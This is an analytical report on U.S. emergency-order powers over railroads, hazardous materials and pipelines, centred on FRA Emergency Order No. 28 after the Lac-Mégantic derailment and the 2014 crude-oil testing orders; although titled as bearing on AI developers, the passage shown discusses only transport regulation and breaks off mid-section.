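# Emergency orders to railroads and pipeline operators after disasters, and what they would mean for AI developers

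## The powers to order first and hold a hearing later

An emergency order takes effect before the companies it binds have had a hearing. American agencies normally publish a draft rule and take comments before they issue a rule for an industry, and they normally give a company notice and a hearing before they act against it. But for a few kinds of danger, Congress has let regulators act at once and hear objections afterwards, which the Supreme Court has accepted where the danger is urgent. Railroads, shippers of hazardous materials and pipeline operators are all subject to such powers.

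For railroads and hazardous materials, Congress specified in some detail when a regulator may bind a company before giving it a hearing, but wrote almost nothing about when a regulator may bind a whole industry. These questions also arise for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, since a fault in one company's model may well exist in its rivals' models too.

Congress gave these powers to the Secretary of Transportation, who has delegated them to agencies within the department. The head of the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, holds the railroad power and the hazardous-materials power for goods that move by rail (49 CFR 1.89). The head of the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which regulates pipelines and the movement of dangerous goods, holds the pipeline power and the hazardous-materials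 power more generally (49 CFR 1.97). A tank car full of crude oil therefore falls under two agencies and two statutes. The Secretary can still issue orders directly, and did so in February 2014 to everyone who ships or carries crude oil by rail in tank cars. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Amended and Restated Emergency Restriction/Prohibition Order* (2014) soon replaced that order.

### The railroad power, clause by clause

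The railroad power dates from the Federal Railroad Safety Act of 1970. Its current text, 49 U.S.C. 20104 (*Emergency authority*), is short, and most of its clauses matter to a company that receives an order.

The Secretary's decision must come "through testing, inspection, investigation, or research", so suspicion without evidence is not enough. But Congress set no minimum amount of evidence, and the investigation need not be complete. FRA issued Emergency Order No. 28, on parked trains, 32 days after the July 6, 2013, derailment at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Canadian investigators had not finished investigating the accident when the U.S. Department of Transportation issued its amended crude-oil order in 2014.

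The evidence must then support a finding that one or more unsafe conditions or practices have created an "emergency situation" involving a risk of death, injury or serious environmental damage. Congress added the environmental part in 2008. The Secretary does not have to find that anyone broke a rule, or that harm will come within any particular time.

Section 20104 has the Secretary make a finding about a condition or practice rather than a company, which is largely why an order can cover a whole industry. The order can go to one railroad if the danger lies in its signals, or to all railroads if they generally park trains in the same unsafe way. The section contains no separate test for an industry-wide order, meaning one addressed to every company that does a described activity, and no extra procedural step before the Secretary issues one. FRA used the section both ways within a few months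 in 2013. Emergency Order No. 28 covered railroads generally. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced that it required them, among other things, to have a qualified employee inspect equipment that emergency responders had been on, under or between before anyone left the train unattended. Emergency Order No. 29 applied only to the commuter railroad Metro-North and followed a fatal derailment. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013), it required Metro-North to modify its signal system so that trains obeyed speed limits, and to put two qualified employees on trains at major speed restrictions until the work was done.

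The Secretary may order "restrictions and prohibitions" that are necessary to abate the situation. Read narrowly, those words cover only stopping an activity, but both orders required railroads to take steps such as writing procedures, inspecting equipment, rebuilding signals and adding staff. The orders fit the phrase if each duty is treated as a condition, so that a railroad may not run (or park) a train unless it has taken the required step. On that reading, the phrase excludes rather little, and the practical limit is the word "necessary".

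The Secretary may order all this "immediately" and "without regard to section 20103(e)". Section 20103 gives the Secretary the everyday power to make regulations and issue orders for every area of railroad safety. Its subsection (e) calls for a hearing first, but section 20104 removes that step for emergency orders. An emergency order can therefore impose, on the day FRA signs it, the same sort of duty that a regulation would take months to impose.

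The order must describe the condition or practice that causes the emergency and set out "standards and procedures for obtaining relief from the order", so a railroad can see from the order what it would have to show, and to whom, to get relief. The order has no fixed expiry date, and the Secretary may keep it in force for as long as the emergency lasts.

After the agency issues an order, a company can file a petition for review, which asks the agency to reconsider it. The Secretary must then offer a hearing under section 554 of title 5, the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that governs formal, trial-type proceedings. Under the eCFR's *Presiding officer; powers* (49 CFR 211.73), either the FRA Administrator or an administrative law judge presides, and the decision may set aside, modify or affirm the order. The official who signed an emergency order may therefore also judge it. FRA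 has never replaced these procedures with permanent ones, and the eCFR's *General* provision that opens them was still labeled "interim" in August 2026.

The main protection against a slow review is a 30-day limit. If a company petitions and FRA has not finished the review within 30 days of issuing the order, the order lapses, unless the Secretary decides in writing that the emergency situation still exists. But without a petition, the order continues past 30 days. On a plain reading, a petition that arrives after day 30 comes too late to trigger the limit. The Secretary, who can override the limit, also issued the order. Still, the limit forces a second, written decision within a month, which a court can examine.

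Any contested case is likely to require that second decision. For orders that take defective track out of service, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Issuance and review of emergency order* (49 CFR 216.25) first provides for a conference with the petitioner, at the earliest date the petitioner will accept. A petitioner who is still dissatisfied has 15 days to request a hearing, which must begin within 14 days of the request. If a railroad took all 15 days, the hearing could begin as late as 29 days after the conference. The statutory month would be over or almost over by then, so without a written finding the order would lapse before the hearing began or soon after.

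### The employee who can sue for an order

Subsection (c) lets a railroad employee sue the Secretary in federal district court to compel an emergency order. The railroad must be engaged in interstate or foreign commerce, and the employee must be someone who may face imminent physical injury at work because the Secretary failed to issue an order "without any reasonable basis". The employee's authorized representative may also sue, which in practice allows unions to bring these cases. The suit must be filed in the district where the alleged emergency is, the district where the railroad has its principal executive office, or the District of Columbia.

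This is unusual, because American courts mostly let agencies decide whom to pursue. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Prosecutorial Discretion of Enforcement Attorneys* (2026), a rulemaking on the agency's own enforcement discretion, cited a 1985 appeals court decision, *Railway Labor Executives Association v. Dole*, for the point that nothing in the railroad safety laws suggested Congress wanted judges to review such choices. Subsection (c) is a deliberate and narrow exception. The court may review the Secretary's inaction only under section 706 of title 5, the general standard for judicial review of agencies. A plaintiff has to show that the Secretary had no reasonable basis for holding back, which is much harder than showing that an order would have been wise. Only railroad workers can sue under this section. Passengers and people who live beside the track cannot, even though a rail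 accident can burn a town, as one did at Lac-Mégantic.

### The hazardous-materials power

In 2005, Congress gave the Secretary a second emergency power, for the transport of hazardous materials. The power, in 49 U.S.C. 5121(d), is an exception to the general rule in subsection (a) that compliance orders require notice and an opportunity for a hearing. As with the railroad power, the Secretary makes a finding after inspection, investigation, testing or research, then issues a written order that describes the danger and how to obtain relief, with a hearing later. But here the Secretary must find an imminent hazard, which may be caused by a violation of the hazardous-materials rules or by an unsafe condition or practice that breaks no rule.

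An "imminent hazard", as the U.S. Department of Transportation restated the definition in the 2014 order, is a condition relating to hazardous materials that presents a substantial likelihood of death, serious illness, severe injury or substantial endangerment to health, property or the environment. The harm must be one that may occur before the reasonably foreseeable end of a formal proceeding to reduce the risk. The definition therefore covers more dangers when the government's ordinary procedures are slower. If a formal proceeding would take two years, a disaster that is substantially likely within those two years qualifies.

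The list of permitted measures is longer than for railroads. Besides restrictions and prohibitions, the Secretary may impose recalls and out-of-service orders, which forbid anyone to move a vehicle, railcar, container or package until specified conditions are met. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency orders* (2011) (49 CFR 109.17) lets PHMSA's associate administrator for hazardous materials safety order the immediate recall of a type of packaging or container whose continued use would be an imminent hazard. Such a recall applies to every company that uses the product. Congress also limited the scope of these orders more tightly, allowing the Secretary to act "only to the extent necessary to abate the imminent hazard".

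| | Railroad power (49 U.S.C. 20104) | Hazardous-materials power (49 U.S.C. 5121(d)) |
|---|---|---|
| Year of origin | 1970 | 2005 |
| Trigger | Emergency situation | Imminent hazard |
| Permitted measures | Restrictions and prohibitions | Restrictions, prohibitions, recalls and out-of-service orders |
| Deadline for a petition | None in the section | 20 days after the order |
| Start of the 30-day limit | Date of the order | Date of the petition |
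| Way to keep the order alive | Written finding that the emergency continues | Written finding that the hazard continues |
| Suit to compel an order | Endangered railroad employee | None in the section |

Because the 30 days for hazardous-materials orders run from the petition, a shipper who waits until day 20 to petition may remain under the order until day 50 without any further finding by the government. This starting point also means the reviewing officials always get a full 30 days. A party takes its petition to an administrative law judge and can then appeal to the Chief Safety Officer, according to *Hazmat order petitions for review*, a database entry from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure. The judge's report is due within 25 days of the petition under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Petitions for review of emergency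 orders* (49 CFR 109.19), which leaves the Chief Safety Officer about five days. If the agency head extends the order by a written finding, the extension lasts until the petition is decided.

Pipelines came last: PHMSA (2019) wrote its permanent procedures for a similar power that Congress had created in 2016.

### How FRA describes its own use of the power

FRA first published its statement of enforcement policy in 1988 and has amended it many times since. The statement is now Appendix A to the eCFR's *Railroad Safety Enforcement Procedures* (49 CFR Part 209). In it, FRA calls the emergency order "perhaps" its "most sweeping enforcement tool" because an order can address unsafe conditions and practices "whether or not they contravene an existing regulatory or statutory ...". The 2005 hazardous-materials power also extends to unsafe practices that break no rule, so this feature is no longer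 unique within the department, although FRA describes it that way.

FRA also says in the policy statement that it can issue emergency orders to railroads it has chosen to exempt from its regulations, such as "plant railroads", which run entirely inside a steel mill or similar site. It describes these exemptions as self-imposed and says they "in no way constrain" its emergency power. That power extends to every railroad over which Congress gave the agency jurisdiction. The only large group outside it is urban rapid transit with no connection to the national network, such as the New York subway. Regulators can therefore keep their everyday rules narrow and still act if a danger turns up somewhere they had decided not to regulate.

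FRA writes that it has used the power "sparingly", given its "extraordinary nature". The numbering supports this. FRA reached Emergency Order No. 28 in August 2013, 43 years after the 1970 act, which is about two orders every three years if the series began with the act. But "sparingly" describes past practice and does not commit FRA to anything, so a future administrator could issue ten orders in a year without breaching the policy.

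### Fines, advisories and ordinary rules

FRA uses other enforcement tools far more often than emergency orders. The policy statement in the eCFR describes civil penalties as the primary enforcement tool. The penalty for a railroad safety violation ordinarily ranges from $1,114 to $36,439, but the maximum rises to $145,754 where repeated violations or gross negligence have created an imminent hazard of death or injury, or have actually killed or injured someone. FRA can impose a fine only after someone has broken an existing duty. An emergency order creates a duty, and a railroad that ignores it can be fined.

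FRA can also issue compliance orders and bar individuals from safety-sensitive work, both after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Under the hazardous materials chapter, 49 U.S.C. 5122(b), the Secretary may also ask a federal district court to suspend or restrict shipments that pose an imminent hazard. Such a case may have the same substance as an emergency order, but a judge considers it before the restriction starts.

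A safety advisory is nonbinding advice published by a regulator. On August 7, 2013, the day of Emergency Order No. 28, FRA and PHMSA also issued Safety Advisory 2013-06, which made recommendations to railroads and to offerors, the companies that hand hazardous material to a carrier and must classify it. The U.S. Department of Transportation said railroads "are expected to follow" the recommendations, but only the order was legally binding. Advice can also be a step toward an order. In August and November 2013, the two agencies urged offerors to classify their cargo properly, and in February 2014 the Secretary issued an emergency order on the proper testing and classification of crude oil.

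Agencies ordinarily make binding regulations through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which they publish a draft, take comments, and then issue the rule. This can take months even for an easy rule, such as the Federal Railroad Administration's (FRA) 2026 rule on enforcement discretion, which FRA described as putting existing practice into writing. FRA proposed the text on July 1, 2025, received three comments, and published the final version on April 28, 2026, to take effect 30 days later, almost eleven months after the proposal. Two rail unions objected. SMART-TD, which represents transportation workers, feared that the largest railroads could "argue away infractions", and the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen expected confusion and uneven enforcement. Both asked FRA to define its terms. FRA refused, and had to publish its reasons before the rule could bind anyone. Under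 an emergency order, companies are already complying while that exchange happens.

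## Emergency Order No. 28 after the Lac-Mégantic derailment

Late on July 5, 2013, an engineer working alone for the Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA) parked a crude oil train for the night at Nantes, Quebec. The train had 72 loaded tank cars and stood on the main track, on a slope running down to the town of Lac-Mégantic about seven miles away. FRA gave the slope as 1.2 percent in its order a month later, but the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* put the average where the train stood at 0.92 percent.

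Air brakes slowly leak once no locomotive is running to pump air into them, so a parked train needs hand brakes, which a crew member tightens one car at a time. Railroads use the word securement for setting hand brakes and other devices so that a parked train cannot roll. The engineer set seven hand brakes, on the five locomotives and two other cars, and none on the tank cars. The engineer then had to check that the hand brakes alone would hold the train. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, the engineer ran this test with the locomotives' air brakes still on, which gave the false impression that the hand brakes were enough.

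The engineer left one locomotive running to keep up the pressure in the air brakes, although it was smoking heavily, and went to a hotel. At 11:40 p.m. someone reported a fire on the locomotive. Firefighters put it out by cutting off the fuel. They then left, as did a track foreman MMA had sent, who had no background in operating locomotives. With no engine running, the air brakes lost pressure, and just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It reached 65 mph and derailed near the center of Lac-Mégantic at about 1:15, spilling some six million liters of oil. The fires and explosions killed 47 people.

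FRA's administrator, Joseph Szabo, signed Emergency Order No. 28 on August 2, 27 days after the derailment, and the Federal Register published it on August 7. By then, the Canadian investigators had determined that the braking force was too weak to hold the train on the slope, but they had reached no final conclusions and did not publish their full report until August 2014.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) also had to explain why an accident in Quebec justified an order to American railroads. In its *Emergency Order Establishing Additional Requirements for Attendance and Securement* (2013), it argued that freight railroads work in much the same way in both countries and that some operate in both. MMA itself had about 510 miles of track in Maine, Vermont and Quebec, and the oil had come from North Dakota.

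### The evidence for an emergency

FRA's evidence that American railroads were parking trains badly was its inspectors' record of nearly 4,950 securement defects since January 2010, or about 1,483 a year. The inspectors were enforcing a 2001 rule that requires enough hand brakes to hold a train with its air brakes released. FRA said they could inspect only a small percentage of all trains, but it did not say how many parked trains they had checked. Without that number, we can't tell whether railroads were securing one parked train in ten badly or one in a thousand.

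Poor securement caused a small share of train accidents. FRA attributed 35.7 percent of train accidents from 2009 through 2012 to human factors, and about 8.5 percent of the human-factor accidents between 2011 and April 2013 to improper securement. *Securement of Unattended Equipment* (2015), the FRA rule that replaced the order, gave firmer numbers. From 2010 to May 2014, securement errors caused about 264 of roughly 8,976 reported accidents, or 2.9 percent. About 98 of those 264 involved equipment marked as carrying hazardous materials.

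Crude oil shipments on American railroads rose from about 65,600 carloads in 2011 to about 257,450 in 2012, largely because of new production in North Dakota. Railroads often moved the oil in trains made up almost entirely of oil cars.

To show what such a train could do, FRA described four ethanol derailments between 2009 and 2012, in Illinois, Ohio (twice) and Montana. The Illinois fire killed one person and forced the evacuation of about 600 homes. FRA acknowledged that none of the four trains had rolled away. The order also lists older accidents involving poisonous gases, including a 2005 collision in Graniteville, South Carolina, where a misaligned switch sent a train into a parked one and escaping chlorine killed nine people. In 2015 FRA acknowledged that none of these older accidents involved a train rolling away either. The accidents in the order show how much harm hazardous cargo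 can do once a train derails, but not how often parked trains run away.

In the same order, FRA called the transport of hazardous materials by rail "extremely safe". In 2011, hazardous materials escaped in only 20 accidents, against about 2.2 million shipments, or one for every 110,000. This is consistent with finding an emergency if an emergency depends on how bad an accident could be as well as how likely it is, and the railroad statute sets no minimum probability. FRA's argument, put together from different parts of the order, was that railroads often secured trains badly, that far more trains now carried enough flammable liquid to destroy part of a town, and that Lac-Mégantic had shown what can happen when a train carrying oil is badly secured.

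This reasoning is fairly persuasive about the danger but less so about the timing. Nothing on American track changed on July 6, 2013. Inspectors had been finding defects for more than three years, and oil traffic had been climbing since 2011. The only change was that everyone now knew how bad a runaway could be. If that is enough, a regulator can find that a condition that has existed for years is an emergency once an accident somewhere shows how much harm it can cause.

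A second weakness of the formal finding is that FRA claimed "gaps in the regulatory scheme" when its main evidence was that railroads had broken existing rules. In the same document, it wrote that those rules substantially reduce the risk when railroads follow them. The missing safeguard was a second person to check the first person's work. FRA more or less conceded this in 2015, when it described the order's primary goal as getting railroads to comply better with existing requirements.

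### The plan that each railroad wrote for itself

The order applied to every railroad on the national network. Railroads had to start complying immediately and finish by September 1, 2013, 30 days after Szabo signed it. It covered main track and sidings outside yards and terminals, because FRA considered yards suitable places to leave a train. Yards tend to have the right terrain, and railroad workers are usually nearby.

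The first of the six requirements barred a railroad from leaving a train with certain hazardous cargo unattended outside a yard until the railroad had written, adopted and begun to follow a plan. The plan had to identify the specific locations and circumstances in which the railroad would leave such trains unattended, and justify each choice with an analysis of the safety risks and of anything that reduced them. The railroad had to notify FRA before operating under the plan and provide a copy on request. FRA would "monitor" the plans, and if it found a justification inadequate, the railroad had to keep someone with its trains until it had fixed the plan.

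FRA stated that it did not intend to approve any plan. It later explained that approving each one could take considerable resources, and it did expect 491 plans, all due within a month. The order also put the burden of delay on the railroads. A railroad had to staff its parked trains until it had a plan, but it could use the plan as soon as it had written it and told FRA, whereas an approval system would have made it wait for the agency to read even a good plan. Because each railroad had to study its own sidings, FRA could regulate thousands that it had never studied.

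The drawback is that a bad plan stays in force until FRA happens to read it. Riverkeeper, a New York environmental group, objected to this when FRA proposed to make the system permanent. It called the justification a "loophole" and the lack of advance review an "abrogation of responsibility". FRA replied that the plans only determine where a train may stand, and that the hand brake rules apply wherever it stands. This partly answers the objection, but the location also matters a good deal, as it did at Nantes, and FRA had not defined "sufficient" in "sufficient safety justification".

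### Which trains the order covered

An appendix set two thresholds. The first was five or more tank cars of materials that are poisonous to inhale, such as chlorine or anhydrous ammonia. The second was 20 or more rail cars or portable tanks of those materials, flammable gases, flammable or combustible liquids, the more dangerous classes of explosives, or certain other listed substances.

Suppose a 60-car freight train has 22 tank cars of crude oil, and its crew reaches the legal limit of 12 hours on duty at a siding ten miles from the nearest yard. The train is over the 20-car threshold, so the crew may leave it only if the railroad's plan allows trains like this one to be left unattended at that siding. If the plan doesn't, the railroad has to send a fresh crew or someone to stay with the train. FRA estimated in 2015 that attending a standing train costs about $470 each time.

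Suppose the same train had dropped off four of its oil cars earlier in the day. With 18 oil cars and no other hazardous cargo, it would fall below the threshold, and the crew could leave it at the siding without any plan. They would still have to set enough hand brakes, because the 2001 rule applies to every parked train. Eighteen cars of crude oil could still cause a terrible fire. FRA had to set a threshold somewhere, but it did not explain in the order why it chose 20, or five. The Association of American Railroads (AAR), which represents the largest railroads, went further by voluntarily applying the order to trains with even a single tank car of poisonous gas or liquid.

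### The other five requirements

For trains over the thresholds, the second requirement added steps to parking. The crew had to lock the cab of the controlling locomotive or remove and secure the reverser, the handle that sets the direction of travel and that the locomotive needs to drive the train. They also had to tell the dispatcher how many hand brakes they had set, the train's weight and length, the slope and terrain, any relevant weather and the type of equipment. The dispatcher had to write this down, and the dispatcher or another qualified employee then had to confirm with the crew that the train met the railroad's own requirements. FRA expected this exchange to make the crew think through what they had done and to let someone else catch a mistake.

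The third requirement was that railroads review, and if necessary change, how many hand brakes they required and how they checked that the number was enough. FRA set no number. It expected the number needed to vary with weight, slope, weather and equipment, and it wanted a margin because some people tighten a brake harder than others.

The fourth requirement was that crews discuss securement before any job that would involve it. The fifth required railroads to inspect a train after emergency responders had been at it, which addressed what had happened at Nantes after the engineer left. The sixth required railroads to notify all affected employees of the order.

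As worded, the third, fourth and fifth requirements also applied to trains below the thresholds. The review of hand brakes covered "all unattended trains and equipment", and the briefings covered any train or vehicle. FRA had found an emergency only for trains carrying the listed cargo. It could answer that teaching crews two ways to park a train would be impractical, but its emergency power allows it to act only to abate an emergency, and some of these duties applied to trains outside the emergency it had found.

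A railroad risked a civil penalty of up to $105,000 for violating the order or the terms of its own plan for alternate protection. FRA could also fine individuals who willfully broke a prohibition, remove unfit individuals from safety-sensitive work, seek an injunction through the Attorney General, and pursue criminal penalties for falsified reports.

A railroad could ask for special approval to meet the order by another method that was at least as safe. FRA's associate administrator for railroad safety could grant this approval without amending the order.

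### How well the order fitted the accident

We can compare FRA's August 2013 order with the 18 causes and contributing factors that the Transportation Safety Board of Canada eventually listed. FRA was right to focus on how trains were parked. When the Lac-Mégantic train started to roll, the total braking force was about 146,000 pounds. The locomotives' leaking air brakes were still supplying about 97,400 pounds of that, and the seven hand brakes only about a third of the total. The investigators concluded that without the air brakes, the train needed at least 17 hand brakes and possibly as many as 26.

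The required call to a dispatcher might well have exposed the problem. The engineer telephoned the controller in Farnham, Quebec, to report that the train was secure, and that controller was a qualified engineer who had secured trains at Nantes before. Under FRA's procedure, the engineer would have had to give the number of hand brakes set, which was seven. MMA's rules required at least nine for a train of that length, but nine would not have held it either. If the controller had asked for two more, the call would have fully met the second requirement and the train would still have run away. To prevent the accident, MMA would also have had to raise its minimum, which the third requirement could have brought about, or the engineer would have had to do the brake test properly. The extra work was small. In the investigators' trials on a similar train, shutting down four locomotives and setting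 hand brakes took 9 minutes and 20 seconds with seven brakes and 17 minutes and 20 seconds with 18.

Two other requirements corresponded to what happened in the accident. MMA had never documented a risk assessment of leaving trains on the slope at Nantes, and the order made railroads justify each such place in writing. After the fire, the only MMA employee at the scene was a track foreman, and the order called for a qualified person to check that the train was secured.

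The requirement to lock the cab or remove the reverser had less to do with the derailment. Investigators listed unlocked cabs as a risk but not a cause, since nobody tampered with the train and the firefighters followed railway instructions.

The order did not address several failures that the investigators did count as causes. MMA had repaired the lead locomotive's engine with an epoxy-like material that was too weak, which led to the fire. A safety device on that locomotive was not wired to apply the brakes when the firefighters switched off the electrical breakers. No physical barrier stood between the train and the town, although the siding beside it had a derail, a device that forces runaway cars off the track. Many of the tank cars broke open. MMA trained and supervised its crews poorly, and Transport Canada, the regulator, did not make the company fix recurring problems.

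In 2015 FRA said it had acted or was acting on each of the 18 factors, which is hard to accept literally because three of them concern Transport Canada's own oversight. It is fairer to say that FRA correctly identified, from very little information, how the train had got loose, but that an order about parking could do little about poor maintenance or a weak safety culture at one company.

Transport Canada had issued its own emergency directive on July 23, 2013, ten days before FRA acted, and it was stricter in some important ways. FRA let railroads leave hazardous trains unattended under a plan, but the directive forbade them to leave a locomotive coupled to even one loaded tank car of dangerous goods unattended on a main track. It also required at least two crew members on such trains, while FRA only recommended that railroads review their staffing. The investigators could not conclude that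 a second person would have prevented the accident. The other provisions were closer to FRA's. Railroads had to protect cabs from unauthorized entry, remove reversers, and apply hand brakes and air brakes according to how long they left a train. The directive was set to expire on December 31, 2013, and a companion order gave Canadian railroads 120 days to write permanent rules. Those rules kept the two-person crew requirement but, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, apparently dropped the ban on leaving dangerous goods unattended on the main track. Some of the new braking provisions also looked weaker than the directive's.

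### Compliance, relief and the paperwork estimate

The industry did not publicly resist the order. Union Pacific, one of the largest American railroads, announced that it would "fully comply" and listed the steps it would take, which were essentially FRA's requirements restated for its employees.

AAR and the American Short Line and Regional Railroad Association, which represents smaller railroads, jointly petitioned FRA for one change. FRA published guidance on the order on August 21 and partly granted the petition on August 27, before the deadline. Employees who left equipment on the main track while switching (sorting and moving cars) no longer had to call the dispatcher first. In return, they had to make sure that the air brakes were in emergency application and the hand brakes were set as the 2001 rule required, and they had to have shown that they knew the securement rules.

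The Federal Railroad Administration later described the order as "amended" by this letter. Special approval thus corrected the order for the whole industry within 25 days of signing, although the order seems to present it as a way for one railroad to propose its own method. It was also quicker than a petition for review because it needed no formal hearing.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) put no cost estimate in the order. It released its first figures because federal law requires an agency to get clearance from the White House Office of Management and Budget before making companies collect information. On August 30, two days before the railroads' deadline, FRA's *Request for Emergency Processing of Collection of Information* (2013) asked for that clearance by September 1. FRA estimated that the order would affect 655 railroads and 100,000 employees and take 1,981,133 hours a year.

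About 98 percent of that time, 1,950,000 hours, was for job briefings, which were required for ordinary freight as well. FRA assumed 23.4 million briefings of five minutes each, or about 20 hours a year for every employee. It estimated that the plans, the order's central safety measure, would take 40 hours each, or 19,640 hours in total.

By December, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Proposed Agency Information Collection Activities; Comment Request* (2013) had cut the estimated total to 229,643 hours. The agency gave no reason in that notice and had received no comments on its previous one. In August, everything except the briefings had added up to only about 31,000 hours, so almost all of the cut must have come from the briefings. FRA's estimate of how many securement reports crews would make to dispatchers each year rose from 2,600 in August 2013 to 26,000 in 2015. These were guesses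 made in a hurry, and anyone relying on such estimates for an emergency order should expect errors of this size.

### From emergency order to permanent rule

Safety Advisory 2013-06, which accompanied the order, made eight recommendations. Several overlapped with the order, such as removing reversers and reviewing securement procedures. Others recommended steps that regulators were not yet ready to require, such as railroads reviewing crew staffing and security risks, and shippers testing their crude oil. The oil on the Lac-Mégantic train had been classified as less dangerous than it was.

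FRA then took both documents to its Railroad Safety Advisory Committee, a standing body in which railroads, unions, shippers, suppliers and others try to agree on proposed rules. The committee held an emergency session on August 29, 2013, and assigned the subject to a working group, which met four times and approved a recommendation on March 4, 2014. The full committee announced its approval, by majority vote, on April 2. FRA proposed a rule in September 2014 and published the final version in August 2015. FRA had issued the order 27 days after the accident, but the final rule took another two years, even though the industry was already complying with most of it and had helped to draft it.

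| Subject | 2013 order | 2015 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for leaving hazardous trains outside yards | Required | Kept, but main track right beside a yard is now exempt |
| Materials poisonous to inhale | Covered from 5 tank cars | Covered from 1 tank car |
| Flammable liquids and other listed cargo | Covered from 20 cars | Still covered from 20 cars |
| Controlling locomotive | Lock the cab or remove the reverser | Lock the cab, with the reverser as a backup |
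| Check by a second person | Required, with a written record by the dispatcher | Required, without a record |
| Review of hand brake numbers | Required | Dropped |
| Job briefings | Required | Kept |
| Inspection after emergency responders | Required | Kept, "as soon as safely practicable" |
| Locks on locomotives left outside yards | No duty to install | Required after March 1, 2017 |

The rule made AAR's voluntary one-car threshold law and adopted AAR's own deadline for installing locks. Unions and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal accident investigator, wanted the locks within 18 months, but FRA saw no basis for hurrying railroads that were already installing them. The rule also made some older expectations explicit. For example, in most situations a crew must set at least one hand brake on unattended equipment, even on level ground.

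FRA dropped the review of hand brake numbers because it believed railroads had completed it, but it did not require a fixed number instead. In October 2014 Canada had begun to require a specific number of hand brakes based on a train's weight and the slope of the track, and both the North America Freight Car Association and New York State's transportation department wanted something similar. FRA refused, arguing that a formula could not capture every local condition and might require too many brakes in one place and too few in another. MMA's minimum of nine, which ignored the slope, shows how badly a simple table can fail. But a formula that includes weight and slope would avoid that error, and an inspector could check a parked train against it on the spot.

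The sharpest dispute was over the dispatcher's written record. The NTSB, California's utilities commission, New York State, the freight car association and Riverkeeper all wanted FRA to keep it. The NTSB pointed out that FRA had offered no data to support its claim that crews and dispatchers were having the required conversations without a written record. The record would also help the next crew know how many brakes to release and help investigators after an accident. FRA answered that it only needed the conversation to happen, and that an inspector could interview the two people involved. Dropping the record saved railroads an estimated $86,700 a year, about $130 per railroad. The critics seem to have had the better argument, because that is a small saving for giving up the only written evidence of how a crew had secured a train full of oil or chlorine.

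That saving, from ending the record-keeping that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had imposed in 2013, nevertheless made up about 84 percent of the rule's estimated benefits. FRA compared the rule with the situation at the time, when the order was already in force, so it counted most of the duties carried over from the order as costing nothing. It estimated the rule's costs at $86,685 over 20 years and its benefits at about $1.16 million, using a 7 percent discount rate. It did not estimate the value of preventing another Lac-Mégantic, because such rare disasters are hard to quantify. Its accident figures combined the years before and after the order, so they could not be used to tell whether the order had reduced runaways. FRA rescinded Emergency Order No. 28 on the day the rule took effect, 60 days after publication, when the order had been in force for about 26 months.

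## Three orders on crude oil trains, 2014 and 2015

Emergency Order No. 28 dealt with parked trains, but moving oil trains kept derailing. The Department of Transportation responded with three more industry-wide orders. In February 2014 it ordered shippers to test their crude oil, in May 2014 it ordered railroads to tell state authorities about their largest shipments, and in April 2015 it ordered certain trains to slow down in big cities.

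Anthony Foxx, the Secretary of Transportation, signed both 2014 orders under the hazardous-materials power. PHMSA supplied much of the evidence for the testing order but issued neither order. Sarah Feinberg, FRA's acting administrator, signed the 2015 order under the railroad power.

### Why the grade of the oil matters

Federal rules sort flammable liquids into three packing groups, from I, the most dangerous, to III, the least. For crude oil, the group depends on the boiling point and the flash point, which is the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapor to ignite. The offeror must determine the group, which limits the tank cars it may use. Cars for groups I and II typically have a thicker shell, better shields at the ends and more protection for the top fittings, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. Oil in Packing Group III could travel in cars without those features.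 An offeror that classified its oil as less dangerous than it was could therefore use a weaker car, and firefighters at a derailment would have the wrong information about what was burning.

The Secretary had good evidence that this was happening. Canadian authorities had tested oil from nine undamaged cars of the Lac-Mégantic train, which was traveling as Packing Group III, and found that it belonged in Packing Group II. In August 2013, PHMSA and FRA had also begun Operation Classification, nicknamed the "Bakken Blitz" after the shale formation that supplied much of North Dakota's oil. Inspectors arrived unannounced to take samples for testing. In its amended order of March 2014, the U.S. Department of Transportation reported that offerors had put some of the sampled oil in too mild a group and that PHMSA had proposed $93,000 in fines. The department did not report how many samples the inspectors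 had taken or how many had been misclassified, so we can't tell how common the mistake was.

FRA's audits of loading sites showed how the mistake came about. Shippers often relied entirely on a safety data sheet, which typically came from the company receiving the oil and might be based on old tests. At one kind of loading site, storage tanks collected hundreds of truckloads of oil before it went onto a train. One shipper's own information gave a flash point of 68°F, which the department treated as Packing Group I, but the oil was traveling as Packing Group III in a car that the rules did not allow for it.

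The Secretary also cited two derailments. On November 8, 2013, more than 20 cars of a 90-car oil train derailed near Aliceville, Alabama, and the oil in at least 11 of them caught fire. On December 30, a grain train derailed near Casselton, North Dakota, and an oil train on the next track hit one of its cars. Eighteen oil cars ruptured, releasing an estimated 400,000 gallons, and about 1,400 people had to evacuate. But the Secretary did not claim that anyone had misclassified the oil on either train, so these accidents, like the ethanol fires in Emergency Order No. 28, showed only how severe a derailment could be.

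Correct grading would also have done little to change which tank cars carried crude oil. The most common model, the DOT-111, was legal for crude oil, although the NTSB had found that it had "a high incidence of failure when involved in accidents". The testing order kept crude oil out of only a few weaker models. *Crude Beginnings to Regulating the Rail Transportation of Oil* (O'Brien, 2014) reported an estimate that the stricter grading would affect less than 3 percent of the tank cars in use. By the AAR's count, about 78,000 of the 92,000 cars carrying flammable liquids did not meet the industry's own 2011 standard for new cars. The order's main benefit was probably that companies and firefighters would know more about the oil.

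### How the testing order changed in nine days

The original order of February 25 required offerors to test a sample of each "bulk quantity" of crude oil before offering it for transport. The tests had to determine the flash point, the boiling point, corrosivity to steel and aluminum, the presence of compounds such as hydrogen sulfide, the percentage of flammable gases and the vapor pressure. A legal article on Mondaq took this to mean at least one test per trainload, while the JD Supra summary found the frequency unclear. Both noted that the order covered all crude oil moving by rail. The U.S. Department of Transportation's press release, *DOT Issues Emergency Order Requiring Stricter Standards to Transport Crude Oil* (2014), had described the testing as a requirement for Bakken oil.

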